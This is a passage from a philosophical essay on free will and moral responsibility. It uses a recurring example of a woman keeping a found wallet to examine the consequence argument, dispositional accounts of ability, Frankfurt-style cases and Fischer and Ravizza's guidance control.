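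Van Inwagen advises compatibilists to accept that their view has these odd consequences and argue that they are harmless. He points out that the miracles needn't look like miracles; as Hume remarked, raising a feather when the wind is slightly too weak would be as real a miracle as raising a house. The miracles will also never happen, because if determinism is true, nobody ever uses an ability to do otherwise. Van Inwagen rejects an argument by his teacher, Richard Taylor, that such an unused ability is no ability at all. Taylor would challenge people to prevent something that was already determined. Van Inwagen answers that even in an undetermined world, nobody can obey the order "Do something that you aren't actually going to do", yet people may be able to do particular things that they aren't going to do.

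Van Inwagen doesn't claim to have refuted compatibilism and says he is setting out its unwelcome consequences. This describes the dispute better than Graham does when he calls Lewis's reply "decisive". Lewis shows that a compatibilist can consistently say that Dana was able to return the wallet without crediting her with power over the past or the laws, but he doesn't show that she was able to return it. Graham himself says that defeating the argument would not establish compatibilism. An incompatibilist can still hold that people are able to do only what fits the actual past and laws, but this principle is so close to incompatibilism that it will persuade few people who don't already lean that way.

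### From "would not" to "could not"

The friend's claim that anyone exactly like Dana would have kept the wallet supplies at most the first step of the proof. To show that she could not have returned it, the friend also needs the premises about the past and the laws and a rule for getting from them to a conclusion about Dana, or another argument for the same conclusion. The swap doesn't supply these, because it only copies Dana's past. If we then conclude that she had no alternative, we have learned what follows from holding the past fixed, but not whether we should hold it fixed.

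If her choice was undetermined, line 1 is false and the proof fails. The friend would then need Harris's other argument, that chance doesn't give anyone control.

If the consequence argument succeeds, the friend does not need the swap. H describes the world before there were any people, so the proof has no premise about Dana's character, upbringing or brain.

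## Testing an ability by varying the circumstances

Many compatibilists think the swap and the replay are both poor ways to find out what Dana was able to do, because we don't discover what anything can do by putting it in the same conditions over and over. Suppose you are driving at 60 miles an hour and a passenger asks whether the car can do 80. Dennett, reviewing Harris's book, answers that it can, but not in precisely the same conditions, since you would have to press harder on the accelerator. The car would do 60 every time we replayed the last minute, so we would have to change something to learn its top speed.

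### The missed putt

The best-known example comes from a footnote in "Ifs and Cans" (1956) by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. He imagines missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in conditions "as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it in different conditions or if he had tried, since he did try. Yet he adds that further experiments may confirm his belief that he could have holed it that time.

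Dennett thinks that these claims don't fit together. The further experiments would presumably be, say, ten more putts from the same spot, of which Austin sinks nine. Almost everyone would accept that this shows he could have sunk the original putt. But the ten putts don't reproduce the original conditions. The sun is slightly lower, the green is slightly drier, and Austin is older and perhaps more tired or more relaxed. Dennett argues that we learn something from the experiment only because of these differences. An ability has to persist when conditions vary, so if nothing varied, we would learn no more from ten putts than from one.

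He had defended the general point in *Elbow Room* (1984), arguing that nobody has a practical reason to ask whether a person could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances and internal state, because those circumstances will never recur. When we ask whether someone could have done otherwise, we want to know what to expect of them in similar circumstances.

Austin has a defence in the rest of his footnote, which says that human abilities are by nature liable to fail on occasion, sometimes for no reason. If that is right, his putt may have had a 90% chance of going in even with every detail fixed, and sinking nine out of ten similar putts would be some evidence for this. Dennett is therefore too quick to say that further experiments could not confirm Austin's belief. But Austin might equally sink nine out of ten if determinism is true and small differences in the grass decide each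 putt. The experiment would show that he is good at short putts, but not which of these possibilities is true.

Dennett applies the same test to choices. In his example, a bridge player thoughtlessly plays her ace when she should have played her six. If determinism is true, she would play the ace again in an exact replay, and so would a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card in the suit. But the doll would play the ace whatever the circumstances, whereas the player could have played the six if it had occurred to her.

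### Harris: that very putt

Harris accepts nearly all of this. He agrees that Austin's record over many rounds is the right evidence of his skill as a golfer. He also holds that with every atom and charge in the same place, Austin would miss the same putt a trillion times in a row. Austin could have sunk the putt if "could" refers to his general abilities, but not if it refers to that very putt in exactly the same conditions. Dennett treats the second sense as a distraction, while Harris thinks it is the one with moral consequences.

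Harris argues for this by asking why Austin missed. When we say that a good golfer could have made an easy putt, we imply that something went wrong, so some condition he needed for success was absent. Perhaps it was effort, of a sort he was generally capable of making. Harris answers that some condition necessary for making the effort was then absent too, which makes the failure to try "just another missed putt". Telling Austin that he should have tried harder may get him to try harder next time, but Harris doesn't think it describes anything Austin could have done on the day.

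Harris then considers the golfer Tiger Woods. When Woods misses a three-foot putt, we are more tempted to say that he should have made it than we would be with an average player. But a miss by Woods is more of a fluke, and scolding can do little for someone who hardly ever misses. If we hold people responsible in order to improve them, doing so makes least sense with the most capable people, whom we usually consider the most responsible. Harris presents this as a paradox in the idea of responsibility. A compatibilist could take it as evidence that holding people responsible involves more than trying to improve their performance.

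### Could something have changed her mind?

The science journalist Horgan (2023) wrote *Free Will and the Could-You-Have-Chosen-Otherwise Gambit* after reading *Determined*, the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky's attack on free will. Horgan grants that an exact replica of him in an exact replica of the universe would make the same choice, because its reasons would be identical. He asks instead whether the replica, about to choose, could come across something that changes its mind. For example, he imagines reading a Reddit comment so brilliant that he decides not to write his column. He defines free will simply as conscious choice based on conscious deliberation.

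We can ask the same about Dana. Suppose that as she is about to pocket the money, a photograph of the owner's children falls out of the wallet, or her sister sends a message about the week she lost her wages. If either would have led Dana to return the wallet, her decision depended on what she noticed and thought about.

Horgan's question is too broad, because almost anything can be made to behave differently. A hypnotist might have got Dana to return the wallet, and an engineer could rewire the bridge doll. To learn about Dana's own abilities, we have to ask whether a *reason* would have changed her mind, a condition that philosophers call reasons-responsiveness. Horgan's examples, a good argument and a moving video, fit this narrower question.

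### "She would have, if she had chosen to"

Compatibilists once hoped to capture all this in a single sentence. According to the *conditional analysis*, which G. E. Moore (1912) and A. J. Ayer (1954) developed from an idea in Hobbes and Hume, Dana was able to return the wallet if and only if she would have returned it had she chosen to. The test concerns only possible worlds in which she chose differently, so she can have the ability even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature determined her actual choice.

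The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an incompatibilist objection that this freedom is hollow. If determinism is true, Dana could not have chosen differently, so it seems no help to say what she would have done if she had. The compatibilist replies that the analysis separates what is within her control from what isn't. If she had chosen to post the wallet, it would have reached the owner. If she had chosen to hand it to him that evening, and he had already flown to another continent, she would have failed. This difference between the two acts exists even if determinism is true.

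The analysis still fails, because it counts too few people as able in some cases and too many in others. Austin's putt is a case of the first kind. He chose to hole the putt, tried to, and missed, so the analysis implies that he was unable to hole it. That seems wrong for a skilled golfer with an easy shot.

The more damaging objection, from Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer, is that the analysis also counts too many people as able. In the encyclopedia's example, Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a dog with blond hair. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, since her arms work and her father would not have stopped her, so the analysis implies that she was able to. But she wasn't, because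 she could not have wanted to. Similarly, a man in a coma might well walk across the room if he chose to, but nobody thinks he is able to.

The obvious repair, requiring that the person also be able to choose the act, leads to an infinite regress. If we analyse that ability in the same way, Danielle is able to choose the blond puppy if she would choose it were she to choose to choose it. We then have to ask whether she is able to choose to choose it, and so on.

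According to the encyclopedia, the analysis failed decisively, but this doesn't prove incompatibilism. Danielle's trouble is a psychological condition that most people don't have, so her case gives no reason to think that an ordinary person in a deterministic world is in the same position. The analysis's failure left compatibilists saying that people could have done otherwise, with no account of what this meant.

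### Abilities as dispositions

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara thought that the older compatibilists had the right idea but stated it too crudely. They compare abilities with *dispositions*, such as fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. Defining "fragile" as "would break if struck" runs into problems much like those facing the conditional analysis.

A *mask* leaves a disposition in place but blocks its effect. Wood is disposed to burn when heated, yet it won't burn in a vacuum chamber. A *fink* removes the disposition as soon as anyone tests it. If a glass has a device attached that would harden it the instant anything touched it, the glass is fragile now but would not break if we struck it. Philosophers respond to such cases by looking for a better definition of dispositions, not by concluding that determinism threatens fragility. Smith, Vihvelin and Fara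 propose to do the same for abilities.

Vihvelin's definition refers to a person's intrinsic properties, which are features of their body and brain rather than their surroundings. Dana was able to return the wallet if she had intrinsic properties that, together with her choosing to return it, would have caused her to do so, provided she kept those properties for long enough. The proviso deals with finks, such as a hidden device that would have paralysed Dana as soon as she decided to post the wallet. The device would have removed the properties she needed, but she had them until then, so she had the ability until then too.

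On Fara's account, Dana was able to return the wallet if she was disposed to return it when she tried. Smith's account also covers what people are able to think and believe. In his example, a philosopher called John goes blank when asked a hard question after a talk. A little later, having learned nothing new and given the question no more conscious thought, he realises what he should have said. Smith concludes that John was able to think of the answer at the time. In many nearby possible worlds he does think of it, because of a feature of his mind that he also has in the actual world.

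Whittle's *Dispositional Abilities* (2010) explains how such accounts reply to the consequence argument. Dana was able to return the wallet because she would have returned it if she had tried, but trying would not have changed the distant past or the laws of nature, so she was unable to change those. Her inability to change the past or the laws therefore doesn't imply that she was unable to return the wallet. The reply also strengthens Lewis's by explaining why people can do things that would have required a small exception to the laws but can't bring about such exceptions.

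Danielle's case is still a problem for the account, because she has the eyesight, strength and coordination to pick up the blond puppy and would have succeeded if she had chosen to. Fara replies to cases like hers that nobody is disposed to do anything in conditions that can never arise. Since Danielle cannot try to pick up the puppy, she has no disposition to succeed when she tries. But he admits that it is notoriously hard to say in what sense a neurotic person "cannot" try to face their fears, and without an explanation of that word, the account doesn't answer the question it was supposed to answer.

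Vihvelin replies to the regress by distinguishing the ability to do something from the ability to choose whether to do it. She says an animal or a small child may have the first with little or none of the second. This stops the regress but leaves the ability to choose unexplained, and Whittle thinks compatibilists still need to explain it.

### General and specific ability

Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, imagines that Olivia is sitting in her office when someone locks the door from the outside. She still has the *general ability* to leave, meaning the skill or capacity, since she is awake and, unlike a paralysed person, can walk and turn door handles. But because the door is locked, she lacks the *specific ability* to leave, which is being able to use that skill on a particular occasion. Whittle calls the two "global" and "local" abilities. One of her examples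 is Sally, who can sing but freezes whenever her aunt is in the room. The reverse is also possible, since someone who nearly always fails to jump over a five-foot bar might reliably clear it in one lucky combination of circumstances.

Whittle objects that the dispositional accounts establish only the general ability, which incompatibilists have never denied. Van Inwagen himself wrote in 1983 that determinism is irrelevant to whether someone is a French-speaker, but he thought it might be relevant to whether that person can speak French on a given occasion.

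The specific ability also seems to be the one that matters for responsibility. In Whittle's example, Ben is an excellent swimmer, but someone has tied him to a chair, and he watches as a child drowns in a lake. Ben still has the general ability to swim, since he usually succeeds when he tries, but nobody would blame him for failing to save the child. When we judge him, we want to know whether he could swim while tied to the chair.

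A compatibilist can accept this and point out that Dana was not tied to anything. Specific abilities come in degrees, as Whittle allows, depending on how much of the situation we hold fixed. Even with the same street, the same overdue rent and nobody watching, Dana would have posted the wallet if she had tried. In this respect she is unlike Ben. So if Whittle's objection applies to her, it applies to the earlier step of deciding what to do.

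Whittle makes the point with a thief called Stella, who has no mental disorder and steals after careful deliberation. She has decided against stealing on many similar occasions. Suppose determinism is true, Stella has the neurological property P and is in circumstances C, and by a law of nature anyone with P in C decides to steal. A dispositional compatibilist will want to say P only masks her ability to decide against stealing. But then they must explain why Danielle's condition doesn't also only mask her ability to choose the blond puppy. We can't answer that Danielle's condition is permanent, because she would be just as unable to choose the puppy if it lasted a week. We also can't answer that it is part of her own make-up, since P is part of Stella's.

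Whittle argues that the dispositional accounts don't show that free will is compatible with determinism unless they can tell these two cases apart. She does not conclude that it is incompatible, and says that her argument doesn't require us to hold *every* fact fixed. Kittle reaches a similar conclusion about Vihvelin's account and three other compatibilist accounts of the ability to do otherwise.

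### Schlosser's two-part account

Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, starts by conceding that a general ability is not enough for free will. He then gives one account of the ability to act and another of the ability to choose, which he takes to be the ability to form an intention. Applied to the wallet, the first says that Dana was able to return it if:

1. returning it was in her repertoire, meaning the stock of things that she has the skill and the physical capacity to do;
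2. she would have returned it if she had intended to, and because she intended to; and
3. she was able to form that intention.

The second says that she was able to form the intention if:

4. forming it was in her repertoire; and
5. there is a range of similar possible situations in which she has a reason to return the wallet, forms the intention for that reason, and behaves with at least a minimum of consistency.

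The last requirement excludes flukes. Suppose Dana would return a wallet if she learned that its owner had $20 to last the week, but not if she learned that the owner had only $10. Returning it in the first case would hardly show that she responds to other people's need.

These conditions are sufficient, but Schlosser doesn't claim that they are necessary, so Austin may have been able to hole the putt even though he fails condition 2. Danielle fails condition 4, because she cannot form the intention to pick up a blond puppy. She also fails condition 1, since on most theories a movement counts as an action only if the person performs it with the right intention. In another of Lehrer's cases, a demon paralyses a man whenever he chooses not to act. The man would act if he chose to, but while he is paralysed he can't. Schlosser answers that the paralysis removes the bodily properties that acting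 requires, so acting is not in the man's repertoire.

The regress ends with Dana's reasons. She had power over her intention in that she could have formed it in response to reasons. Schlosser replies that she had no power over the reasons themselves and shouldn't have, because a sensible person responds to the reasons there are and doesn't decide what they will be.

This gives compatibilists a way to distinguish Danielle from Stella. No reason we could offer Danielle would get her to choose the blond puppy. Stella has often decided against stealing, presumably for reasons. If she had noticed a further reason this time, her brain and circumstances would have differed from P and C, so the law would not have applied to her. An incompatibilist will answer that she didn't notice one, and that with P and C as they were, she was bound to steal. Schlosser doesn't claim to disprove this. He says he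 can't give a counterexample to the strongest version of the consequence argument without already assuming compatibilism, and he aims for at least a stalemate.

### A worked example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a three-step method for working out what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. It uses a *structural model*, which is a set of equations that say how each thing depends on others. For Dana, one rule will do:

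**She returns the wallet if honesty + reminder is greater than temptation.**

Honesty is a whole number for how much Dana cares about returning money to its owner. The reminder measures how vividly something brings the owner to mind at that moment. Temptation is one point for every $200 in the wallet, so $1,000 gives a temptation of 5. Nothing reminded her of the owner that day, so the reminder was 0, and she kept the money.

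We can see the money and the lack of a reminder, but we have to infer Dana's honesty, which is hidden. Her keeping the wallet shows only that her honesty is no more than 5. Suppose we also know that, with no reminder, she once returned $400 and once kept $600. Returning the $400 means her honesty is more than 2, and keeping the $600 means it is no more than 3, so it is 3. This fits what she did with the wallet, since 3 + 0 is less than 5.

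We change only the reminder, setting it to 3 as if the photograph had fallen out, and leave her honesty and the temptation as they were. We also ignore what caused the reminder to be missing, much as Lewis's small exception to the laws let one event happen without its usual causes.

*Recompute.* Now 3 + 3 = 6, which is greater than 5, so Dana returns the wallet.

A compulsive thief finds the same wallet on the same street. He cares about owners as much as Dana does, so his honesty is also 3. But his compulsion is 5 however little money is in the wallet, and reminders have no effect on him, so they don't appear in his rule. He returns a wallet only if his honesty is greater than his compulsion.

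| | Dana | The compulsive thief |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, with no reminder | 3 + 0 is less than 5: keeps it | 3 is less than 5: keeps it |
| Exact replay | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Reminder set to 3 | 3 + 3 is greater than 5: returns it | 3 is less than 5: keeps it |

In an exact replay we recompute with nothing changed, so we get the original result whatever the rule is. The replay therefore can't distinguish Dana from the thief, but the varied test can. Both rules are deterministic, since the scores determine what each person does, yet a reminder would have changed what Dana did and not what the thief did. They also differ on Schlosser's fifth condition, because the reminder draws attention to a reason and only Dana responds to it.

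The example depends on knowing the rules, and we could not learn them from one kept wallet. To find out that the thief ignores reminders, we would have to see what he does when he gets one. The result also depends on which variable we change. If we set honesty to 6, even the thief returns the wallet, and the test no longer distinguishes the two people. Anyone who uses the test therefore needs a reason to vary what the two people notice but not what they are like. Schlosser can say that the ability to choose consists in responding to reasons. Knowles, who lets the whole will vary, has to count the thief's compulsion as something outside the thief's will.

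### What the test is good for

The varied test helps with prediction. Suppose Eli wants Dana to collect money for a charity. According to the model, he can trust her with $400 if nothing reminds her whose money it is, and with $1,000 if she gets a reminder of 3. Knowing that she would keep the same wallet again under exactly the same conditions would not help him, because those conditions will not recur.

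Varying the circumstances also helps with training, because it identifies which changes would work. Dana might make a habit of looking for the owner's name before she counts the money. Such habits would not help the thief, who needs treatment for the compulsion itself.

Regret can work in the same way. When Austin kicks himself over the putt, he may notice that he rushed it. If Dana thinks "I could have returned it", and then thinks that she would have done so if she had stopped to look at the address, she has learned something she can use. Why Evolution Is True's *Julian Baggini on free will* (2022) quotes the English philosopher Julian Baggini, who takes up the golfer example from Dennett. Baggini says that in a sense "could have done otherwise" is never literally true, but he considers the thought useful even if it is a fiction. Dennett would not call it a fiction, because he thinks people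 never meant the exact replay when they used the words. Harris agrees that the thought is useful, since he thinks that urging ourselves and one another to do better often works. None of these uses requires us to settle whether Dana could have acted differently with everything exactly as it was.

### "But she had no reminder that day"

The sceptic can accept the whole model and reply that Dana needed a reminder to return the wallet and had none that day, just as something was missing when Austin missed his putt. On this view, the claim that she would have returned it with a reminder only describes what would have happened if she had been luckier.

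It doesn't help much to say that Dana could have reminded herself, because we can add the reminder to the model. Suppose the reminder is 3 if she stops to look through the wallet and 0 if she doesn't, and that she stops only if she isn't in a hurry. That morning she was late for work, and her lateness also depended on something else. Anyone using the model can set a variable by hand and ignore its causes, but Dana can't, because she is part of what the model describes. Harris makes the same point about Austin's effort.

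A compatibilist can reply that this is too much to require of Dana. To set a variable regardless of all its causes, she would have to choose independently of her own character and history, and Harris himself argues that the idea of such a chooser makes no sense. The sceptic will agree that nobody could do this and conclude that nobody has free will. The compatibilist and the sceptic then disagree about whether free will requires this ability.

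Dennett adds that people influence their later choices by reminding themselves of things, reasoning with themselves and building habits. These methods work often enough to be worth using. Dana can use them with some success, but the thief cannot use them to control his stealing. We make the same distinction when we judge excuses. We accept "the door was locked" from Olivia, but we would not accept "nobody reminded me that it was someone else's money" from an adult.

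Harris says it makes sense to treat people who can generally behave well but sometimes lapse differently from people whom no admonishment would change. So he too would treat Dana and the thief differently, to influence what they do next. He denies only that Dana could have done better at that moment, with everything as it was. The varied test can't refute him, because it always changes something. But he still has to show that blame depends on what was possible with nothing changed. The replay can't show this, since it would give the same result for Dana, the thief and a car doing 60.

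## Whether responsibility needs an alternative

Suppose Dana's friend is right that Dana could not have returned the wallet. The friend will say that this excuses her. That excuse assumes that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Most philosophers once took this principle for granted, but in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt named it the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false. If he is right, line 3 of the popular argument fails for blame, and the friend needs another reason to excuse Dana.

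### A watcher who does nothing

Frankfurt thought the principle owed much of its appeal to cases of coercion. Someone who gives in to an irresistible threat could not have done otherwise, and we excuse her, so it is natural to suppose that this is why we excuse her. To test this, he described people who have already decided to do something when someone threatens them with a terrible penalty for not doing it.

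If Dana has decided to keep the money and then receives such a threat, she might panic, forget her decision and keep it out of terror alone. She is then not responsible for keeping it, though she may be responsible for having decided to. Or she might keep it for the reasons she already had, though she would otherwise have given in to the threat. Frankfurt thinks the threat doesn't reduce her responsibility in this second case, because she did what she would have done without it.

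A critic can say that this second Dana did have an alternative, since she could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changed the example. With Dana in the main role, it goes like this:

1. A man called Black wants Dana to keep the wallet, but would rather not show his hand.
2. He waits until she is about to make up her mind. He is an excellent judge of what people are going to decide.
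3. If he saw that she was going to decide to return the wallet, he would make her decide to keep it, and make sure that she did.
4. He sees that she is going to keep it anyway, so he does nothing. Dana keeps the wallet for her own reasons and never learns that he was there.

Frankfurt lets readers choose Black's method. Black might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain, whichever would remove the ability to do otherwise under the reader's own theory of it. A machine or a natural force could also take Black's place.

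Dana could not have avoided keeping the wallet, yet it seems absurd to excuse her because of Black, who did nothing. Frankfurt argues that we could take Black out of the story without changing what Dana did or why she did it. Her lack of an alternative doesn't help explain her act, so he sees no reason to give it weight when we judge her.

Frankfurt proposed a new principle: a person is not responsible for what she did if she did it *only because* she could not have done otherwise. If determinism is true, the causes that make Dana's act unavoidable also bring it about, so in a sense she keeps the wallet because she could not do otherwise. But she also keeps it because she wants the money. His principle excuses the terrified Dana but not this one.

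Here his argument goes beyond what the story about Black supports. Black makes Dana's act unavoidable without playing any part in it, whereas under determinism the past and the laws of nature make her act unavoidable by producing it. Someone could agree with Frankfurt about Black and still think that determinism excuses Dana. Fischer, one of Frankfurt's best-known defenders, accepts this point in *Precis of My Way* (2010). He says determinism might rule out responsibility directly rather than by removing alternatives, but he argues that it doesn't. Pereboom compares determined people with manipulated ones to argue that it does.

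### Is some small alternative always left?

Some philosophers reply that Dana still had an alternative, because she could have kept the wallet as a result of Black's intervention instead of on her own. It was up to her which of these happened, and perhaps we blame her for keeping it on her own.

Fischer calls these leftover alternatives "flickers of freedom". Black needn't wait for Dana to start making the wrong decision. Frankfurt suggests that her face might always twitch shortly before she decides one way and never before she decides the other. If Black watches for the twitch, the only thing that could have gone differently without his stepping in is an involuntary movement of her face. Fischer thinks this is too slight to be the basis of responsibility. He asks how adding an event that is accidental from a person's own point of view could give her control she would otherwise lack. Libertarians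 face much the same question about chance in the replay.

This reply works only if Black can act before Dana has begun to choose. The earlier he acts, the smaller the flicker, but the more he has to know about a choice she hasn't yet made.

### How does Black know?

Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet turned this into the best-known objection to Frankfurt. Suppose Black relies on the twitch. Either the twitch (or something connected with it) determines that Dana will keep the wallet, or nothing does. If something does, her choice is determined, and an incompatibilist won't agree that she is responsible for it. If nothing does, Dana might return the wallet even after her face twitches and Black relaxes, so she has an alternative.

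The half of this dilemma that assumes determinism is weaker than it looks. Many incompatibilists think determinism excuses people because it removes their alternatives. That belief depends on the principle of alternate possibilities, so they can't use it to dismiss a counterexample to the principle. Incompatibilists who think determinism excuses people for some other reason can consistently reject the example, but their view doesn't depend on the principle.

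Even so, many of Frankfurt's followers have looked for a case in which the choice is undetermined and the person still has no alternative. Alfred Mele and David Robb published one in 1998 that doesn't rely on a sign. In it, Bob is deciding whether to steal a car. Someone has started a process in his brain that will make him decide to steal it at a certain moment, unless he makes that decision on his own at that moment. *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case* (Ginet and Palmer 2010) describes the two processes as running at the same time. Bob's own undetermined deliberation ends with the decision to steal, so the planted process does not cause it.

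Critics ask what stops the planted process from causing the decision, since it is deterministic and still running when Bob decides. Mele and Robb answer that Bob is built so that his own deliberation causes the decision if both would produce it at the same moment. To ensure that he cannot decide *not* to steal, they also suppose that the planted process blocks the routes in his brain to any other decision. Pereboom objects that it is then no longer clear that Bob's deliberation is undetermined. He compares an atom that can swerve at random with one that falls through a tube exactly its own width, whose fall may not be undetermined either. Carlos Moya objects that Bob would decide to steal even if he learned that the car had a device that killed thieves, so his deliberation would be too damaged for us to hold him responsible.

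Pereboom's own case, in *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, avoids these difficulties. Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction for a fee he paid when he bought his house. He knows this is illegal, but he probably won't be caught. Only moral reasons could stop him, and only if he gave them a certain amount of attention. He can do this whenever he likes, and he might still decide to cheat afterwards. A neuroscientist has secretly put a device in his brain that would detect this attention and make him decide to cheat. Joe never gives the moral reasons that much attention, and he cheats without the device intervening.

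Nothing here determines Joe's choice, because he could start paying attention at any moment before he makes it. But he can't decide against cheating without first paying attention, which would set off the device. His one alternative is to pay attention. If he had done so, the device would have made him cheat, and he would have been blameless.

Pereboom replies that this alternative is not *robust*. An alternative explains why someone is to blame only if she could have taken it voluntarily, doing so would have left her blameless, and she had some awareness of this. Joe doesn't know the device exists. As far as he can tell, thinking harder would leave him just as free to cheat and just as guilty if he did.

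This case is much better than the original, but it doesn't settle the question. Joe could have given more thought to his moral reasons, as a decent person would have, and a defender of alternatives can say that we blame him for cheating because he failed to. Pereboom will answer that Joe is to blame for the decision itself. Ginet and others object that Joe could at least have avoided deciding *at that moment* by paying attention just then. *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing* defends cases of this kind against that objection, and it is hard to see why the exact minute should matter to whether Joe deserves blame for cheating.

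### Does Black take anything away?

In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin, a compatibilist, thinks that responsibility does require an alternative. She calls the search for better Frankfurt cases a "philosophical dead end". She thinks Black could work in two ways, and Dana is not responsible without an alternative in either.

Black might act only once Dana begins to make the wrong choice. Vihvelin calls this conditional intervention, and finds it in John Locke's example of a man who is happy to stay in a room and doesn't know that the door is locked. The locked door would stop him from leaving, but it doesn't stop him from trying to. Vihvelin agrees that such people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided. If someone had been waiting to force John Wilkes Booth to kill Lincoln, Booth would still be responsible for killing him. But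 Booth would still have had an alternative, because he could have made a different choice.

Black might instead act in advance, on a prediction. Vihvelin calls this counterfactual intervention, and argues that it doesn't take away Dana's ability to do otherwise unless Black actually does something. She imagines betting on heads in an evening coin toss. Her friend Black can foresee how the coin will fall. If he foresees tails, he fixes the coin in the morning, and if he foresees heads, he leaves it alone and does nothing more that day. Tonight's coin is fair, nobody has touched it, and it lands heads. Vihvelin thinks she won fairly, because the coin had an even chance of landing tails. Anyone who knew about Black would be crazy to keep betting against her, but that shows only that the coin never will land tails, not that tails is impossible on every toss.

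In the same way, if Black foresaw that Dana would keep the wallet and went home, she was as able to return it as if he had never existed. Frankfurt let Black bring about whatever conditions would remove her ability, but Black would do so only by intervening, and he doesn't intervene.

Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, makes a similar point about a man who went to London by train and would otherwise have gone by coach. It doesn't follow that he could not have avoided going. She also doubts that Black could make anyone perform an unavoidable *action*. If an earthquake shakes a man's limbs exactly as they move when he dances the samba, he hasn't danced. Similarly, if Black moved Dana's hand, the wallet would end up in her pocket without her having put it there. A follower of Frankfurt will reply that Black would make Dana *decide*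 to keep the wallet, and that she would then act on her decision. Anyone who accepts Alvarez's view and thinks that determinism makes everything we do unavoidable would also have to accept the drastic conclusion that nobody in a deterministic world ever acts.

Vihvelin's argument depends on which facts we hold fixed when we say what could have happened. She grants that there is no possible world where the coin lands tails and Black has all his foresight, intentions and powers. If we hold those fixed, the coin could not have landed tails and Dana could not have returned the wallet. Vihvelin holds fixed only the laws of nature and the state of the coin and its surroundings just before the toss, when Black is far away. Her choice seems right for the coin. But incompatibilists who hold the whole past fixed when they discuss determinism can't easily leave out Black's prediction, which is part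 of that past.

### Judging the process instead of the alternatives

Fischer accepts Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility doesn't require an alternative, and thinks it requires only *guidance control*. In one of his examples, he steers his car to the right, unaware of a fault in the steering that would have made the car go right in exactly the same way if he had tried to go left. He has guidance control, because he steers the car to the right in the normal way, but not *regulative control*, because he could not have made it go left.

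He worked out what this involves with Mark Ravizza in their book *Responsibility and Control*. Someone has guidance control of an act if it results from a process, or "mechanism", that is her own and that responds to reasons. They considered requiring that the process would lead her to act otherwise whenever she had good enough reason to, but this is too strong. It would excuse everyone who sees what she ought to do and gives in to temptation. They also thought it too weak to require only that she would act otherwise in some possible case. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the two conditions they settled on:

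- **Recognising reasons.** With the same kind of process at work, there must be a range of cases in which she would see that she had good enough reason to act otherwise, and these cases must form an understandable pattern.
- **Acting on them.** In at least one possible case, again with the same kind of process, she must see such a reason and act otherwise because of it.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the first condition with an example in which you buy a concert ticket for $50. If you would have recognized that $5 million was too much to pay but would not have recognized that $6 million was, your judgment makes no sense, and you may not be responsible for buying the ticket. The second condition requires only one case because Fischer and Ravizza hold that a process that can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on all of them.

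This is also a counterfactual test. It holds fixed the kind of process that led to the act and varies the reasons. Suppose that Dana's ordinary deliberation led her to keep the wallet, but would have led her to return it if she had known the owner needed the money for medicine. Her deliberation therefore responds to reasons. Black's presence doesn't change this. With him on watch, Dana would have kept the wallet whatever she learned about the owner, but only because a different process, his interference, would have taken over. So Dana can count as responsible under this test even though she had no alternative, which isn't possible under tests of her ability to do otherwise.

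The test also gives the same answer whether or not determinism is true. Fischer wants this because he doesn't think our view of ourselves as responsible should depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature operate with a probability of 100% or 99%.

The condition about acting on reasons seems too easy to meet. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) reports that Mele found it inadequate. A compulsive thief might leave a wallet alone only if picking it up would kill him. That one possible case of acting on a reason would be enough to meet the condition, but it would be harsh to treat him like Dana. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the fear of death would set off a different process. They would then need a way to tell when two processes are of the same kind, and Fischer says only that we have intuitions about clear cases.

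Todd and Tognazzini find a gap in the condition about recognising reasons. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, strangely, he can't see that yours is. If this pattern is understandable, the theory makes him responsible for slapping you, although he could not see why he shouldn't. If it isn't, the theory excuses him even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he could see was a reason not to. They suggest also requiring that the person be able to recognise the reason that actually counted against the act. For Dana, the question is then whether she could see that *this* owner would miss the money.

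### Fault and advice

Van Inwagen thinks the principle of alternate possibilities was never very important. His argument that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise doesn't use the principle, so a counterexample to the principle doesn't refute the argument. He speaks of people being at fault for results. For example, if you promise to feed his cat while he is away and he comes home to find it starved, he will say it is your fault the cat is dead.

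In his example, Henry has made this promise, and then the President invites him to spend a week at Camp David. Henry goes, and the cat dies. The argument can be laid out as follows:

1. If it is Henry's fault that the cat is dead, he should have acted otherwise than he did.
2. If he should have fed the cat, then "You should feed the cat" would have been the right answer if he had asked which of the two to do.
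3. That answer is right only if he was able to feed the cat.
4. So if Henry was never able to act otherwise than he did, the cat's death was not his fault.

If nobody has ever been able to act otherwise, then by the same reasoning nothing is anyone's fault, including lynchings and the Holocaust.

Van Inwagen supports the first step by pointing out that causing a death is not enough for fault. If Henry had come back from West Africa carrying a virus harmless to people and had unknowingly infected the cat, nobody would blame him. For the third step, he imagines that you ask a friend where to take someone to dinner tonight. The friend recommends a restaurant in France. You explain that you have only a couple of hundred dollars, and the friend says he knows you can't go, but it is still his advice.

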